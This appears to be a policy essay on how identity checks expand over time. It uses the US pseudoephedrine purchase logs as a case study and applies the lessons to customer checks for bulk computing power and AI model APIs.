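Nobody has changed their mind, but the people who wanted only cameras have helped to bring about the outcome they most disliked.

California's age signal is the best example of an identity check spreading once new laws could rely on it. In 2025 the state passed a chatbot law with no age check. A year later, when every new device was due to get an age signal, it passed two laws that rely on such a signal. This doesn't prove that the signal led to those laws, since lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had also increased the pressure to act.

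Identity checks can create legal risks as well as financial costs. Volokh uses the example of gun registration, which might later give police grounds to search registered owners' homes. Similarly, once US law required banks to keep copies of customers' records, investigators could obtain those copies without a warrant.

**A law can change attitudes.** People who lack the time to study a question may assume that an existing law is probably sensible, and then accept another law like it. Volokh points to a 1979 Supreme Court ruling that let police record, without a warrant, the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated internet tracking in 2001, most people on both sides took that ruling for granted and argued only over whether internet tracking was similar.

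None of the eight cases clearly supports this mechanism. South Korea comes closest, because real-name rules remain popular there. But the public was already angry about online attacks before the 2007 rule, and without comparable polls from before and after it, there is no way to tell whether the rule changed public opinion.

**A partial rule can seem unfair.** Some people would rather a rule applied to everyone or no one than only to some. The UK's plan to close the "gap" that left chatbots outside parts of the Online Safety Act partly fits this pattern, because ministers pointed to how other services were treated as well as to the dangers of chatbots.

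Appeals to equal treatment can also shrink a rule. The Korean judges objected, among other things, that the real-name rule burdened Korean websites while their foreign competitors escaped it. This is consistent with Volokh's theory, because repeal can satisfy people who dislike unequal treatment.

**Small changes can escape notice.** Volokh argues that voters reasonably ignore minor changes, and that journalists lose interest by the sixth or seventh change. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports is an extreme example, because inflation extended the rule to smaller real amounts without anyone changing it.

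### Cold medicine, a case that might have spread

The eight cases can't show how often identity checks spread. A check that keeps to its original purpose for 20 years attracts few lawsuits or articles, so a list of well-known checks will include too many that spread. Volokh suggested studying cases where a slippery slope seemed plausible but didn't happen.

Someone in 2006 could reasonably have expected US records of cold-medicine purchases to be used for other purposes. Buyers must show photo ID for an ordinary purchase, police can access the records, and Congress created the national requirement in a law that renewed the PATRIOT Act.

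The medicine is pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that people can turn into methamphetamine. *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006), a summary by the DEA, the federal drug agency, lists the limits. A shop may sell one person up to 3.6 grams a day, and a person may buy up to 9 grams in 30 days, including no more than 7.5 grams by mail. Nine grams is about 366 ordinary 30-milligram tablets, which would last one adult more than six weeks at the usual maximum of eight a day.

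The buyer shows a photo ID and signs a logbook with their name and address. The shop adds the product and quantity, and keeps the entry for at least two years. Only a single pack with no more than 60 milligrams, or two tablets, is exempt from the logbook.

The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, gives police access to the logbook but allows its information to be used or shared only to enforce the drug-control statute or recall a product. The statute covers more than methamphetamine, but not burglary, immigration or debt. A shop employee who improperly discloses entries breaks federal law, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

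### What the purchase limits achieved

Many states had acted before Congress did, and 35 introduced restrictions at different times between 2004 and 2006. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used these differences in timing to compare the change in the number of labs discovered in states that had just introduced a law with the change elsewhere in the same months, allowing for each state's existing trend.

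The laws reduced lab discoveries by about five a month per state, or 36%, from an average of 13.9. Production capacity fell by less, around 25%, because the drop was largest among small labs. These figures may slightly understate the effect, since the logbooks also helped police find labs they would otherwise have missed.

Yet Dobkin and colleagues found no significant change in positive drug tests at workplaces or hospitals, no change in drug arrests and no rise in price. They concluded that users had switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, much of it from Mexico. The lost supply may also have been small. Federal officials estimated that US labs other than the largest supplied 35% of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. If that share fell by a quarter, total supply would have dropped by only about 9%, which could easily go undetected in drug test results.

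The study can't isolate the effect of the ID check, because states usually introduced it along with purchase limits and locked cabinets. Its data also end in early 2008, just as the decline in labs was reversing. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013) attributes the later rise partly to a simpler recipe and partly to "smurfing", in which organisers recruit many people to each buy the legal amount. A box that cost $7 or less could resell for $30 to $100. Some recruits used fake IDs, which made the records less useful as evidence.

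States responded with more controls. By 2013 many had adopted electronic tracking, which blocks sales to buyers who have reached the limit, though GAO found that it hadn't reduced the number of labs. Arkansas began to require a prescription from anyone without an Arkansas or military ID. Oregon had required one from everybody since 2006, before the number of labs rose again, and Mississippi began to do the same in 2010.

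Volokh calls this pattern the "enforcement need" slippery slope. Some people would prefer no rule, but once a rule exists they would rather tighten it than watch others flout it. This preference explains the extension of the logs better than any of the four mechanisms above, and it fits Ofcom's push for stronger age checks after people found ways around the first ones.

### How far the logs stayed within their purpose

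Many states now use a shared database for the logs. Congress passed the *Methamphetamine Production Prevention Act of 2008* to make electronic logbooks easier to set up. In 2011, South Carolina became the tenth state to adopt the National Precursor Log Exchange, the database that the credit-reporting company Equifax now runs. Equifax's *NPLEx* lists 38 states that use it to comply with their laws. Equifax's *Methcheck* reports coverage of 90% of these sales nationwide, across more than 42,000 shops.

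The purpose of the purchase logs, which is to help investigators find meth labs, changed much less. In a typical case, reported in the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *DOJ and Vilas County Sheriff's Office Find Meth Lab in Eagle River* (2018), investigators reviewed the purchase records, obtained a search warrant and found a lab.

Indiana went further in 2016, when its courts began sending the database a daily file of people convicted of methamphetamine felonies so that pharmacies would refuse to sell to them. According to Indiana Court Times' *Data Sharing Partnership* (2016), the courts sent 4,062 names in the first two months, and 24 of those people tried to buy the medicine in August. A system for counting grams was now being used to ban particular people. But the aim was still to prevent methamphetamine production, and the legislature had voted for the change.

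No public case appears to show police using the logs to investigate an unrelated crime, but few people were looking, so such use could have gone unnoticed. IAPP's *Drug database passed in South Carolina* (2011), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, noted that privacy groups weren't watching the database. Equifax also advertises the database to police as a way to "locate known suspects" and follow "persons of interest" in near real time, and outsiders can't see whom officers search for.

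There are at least two plausible reasons why records of decongestant purchases kept a narrow purpose. The federal rule names their permitted uses, whereas California's age signal can also be used where "any other applicable law" requires it. The records are also much less useful to a detective than a bank statement. One case isn't enough to tell which reason matters more.

Controls on the medicine have also loosened. Mississippi repealed its prescription requirement in 2021, according to *NPLEx (National Precursor Log Exchange)*, a page from CHPA, the trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines. Those manufacturers paid for the NPLEx database and had a commercial reason to prefer it to a prescription rule. An industry that profits from easy sales can help spread an identity check while resisting a stricter rule.

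### When a legislature chooses the extension

Defenders of wider checks can reply that an extension isn't a failure if elected representatives debated and voted for it. People learn from the first version of a law, and it would be odd to forbid them to act on that. The UK Parliament extended age checks beyond pornography because it thought other content also harmed children. If that judgment was right, it would have been a mistake to limit the checks to pornography.

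This reply works well against the idea that spread is bad in itself. Volokh's definition supports the reply, because a slope is a problem only for people who oppose where it leads. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* adds the philosophical objection that such arguments rely on people being bad at keeping to distinctions. People that bad at it will also fail to tell good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, so perhaps they shouldn't use any.

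The best way to answer this objection is to explain how ID checks spread and what would count as evidence of it. Warning that they "always spread" does neither, and the cold-medicine logs are some evidence that the claim is too simple.

Even though both votes in Volokh's camera example are democratic, the first removes the option of having cameras without face recognition. Under the earlier rule, people may also have handed over data that they would have withheld under the later one. A legislature can reduce both problems by applying an extension of the rule only to newly collected data, or by making the first system hard to reuse. Volokh adds that firm legal limits can help supporters of a modest rule, because people who fear the next step have less reason to oppose the first.

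### Bulk computing power

The US rule on remote computing affects few customers because its threshold is so high. Data centres already hold contracts and bills for customers of that size, so the main new information is who owns those customers. Most of this information describes companies, so it would be less useful for tracking individuals.

Large customers also have fewer alternatives than a shopper buying cold medicine, since a big training run is hard to split between providers. Evidence from methamphetamine is encouraging for controls on a few large suppliers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examines a 1995 government operation against suppliers of the drug's ingredients. The drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and related hospital admissions halved. The effect was temporary, but it was far larger than any effect of asking shoppers for ID.

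Political pressure is strong, but so far it has concerned China and large quantities of chips, which gives officials little reason to identify someone who rents a single server. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of intense oversight by Congress.

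The legal limits are weaker. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold by regulation and skipped the usual comment period, so it could probably lower the threshold the same way. No rule as specific as the one for cold medicine appears to restrict what the government may do with customers' details.

### Model APIs

Model APIs have many customers, including solo programmers, so checking all of them would mean collecting many personal documents. AI companies already hold email addresses, payment details and often prompts. Unlike an ID check for buying decongestants, adding a passport would link a person's name to a record of what they asked, which could interest the police, an employer's lawyers or an immigration agency.

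Switching is also easier. A developer who refuses a check can try another company, buy access through a reseller or run an open-weight model. An organiser can also pay other people to pass the check, as in smurfing. These workarounds weaken the case for the check, but they also give officials and companies a reason to extend it.

Identity checks on APIs could help extend checks to smaller rentals of computing power. If people banned from APIs moved to open-weight models on rented eight-chip servers, officials might want to identify the people who rent those servers, and might lower the amount of computing power that triggers a check.

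AI companies face pressure over copied models, cyberattacks and children's safety, and they can add identity checks without waiting for a law. In the United States, the main limits on reusing data from these checks are the companies' own policies, which they can rewrite. EU law restricts using personal data for purposes incompatible with the one it was collected for. An American law requiring ID from every API customer might face a free-speech challenge, though the Supreme Court's Texas ruling makes the outcome hard to predict.

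### What to expect, and what to watch

These differences suggest that checks on bulk computing power will probably stay narrow unless their purpose changes. Checks on APIs are more likely to reach more people and become a shared layer. Whether they also gain new purposes depends mostly on the law.

| If this happens | Expect this | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Officials stay focused on large training runs and foreign ownership | Only large renters of chips face checks | The threshold survives the comment period that ends on 19 January 2027 |
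| Officials worry more about attackers who use open-weight models | Checks on people who rent small servers | Commerce revives its 2024 proposal, which had no minimum for identity checks |
| Customers often split orders between compute providers | A shared database of customers | The government lets competing providers exchange customer records |
| Fake API accounts keep causing serious harm | ID checks for ordinary models, without any new law | Developers who decline lose access they already had |
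| The government again restricts a model by nationality | AI companies collect citizenship from everyone | Sign-up forms ask about citizenship or residence status |
| Congress requires checks but lists the permitted uses | More people face checks, but the purposes change little | The list has no exception for uses required by other laws |

The prediction about fake API accounts is the easiest to test. If serious abuse continues through 2028 and AI companies still ask only a small share of API customers for ID, the enforcement-need mechanism is weaker than the cold-medicine and UK cases suggest. The prediction about permitted uses is harder to test because secret searches of customer records leave no public trace. A law could make it easier by requiring agencies to publish how often they search the records and for which kinds of offence.
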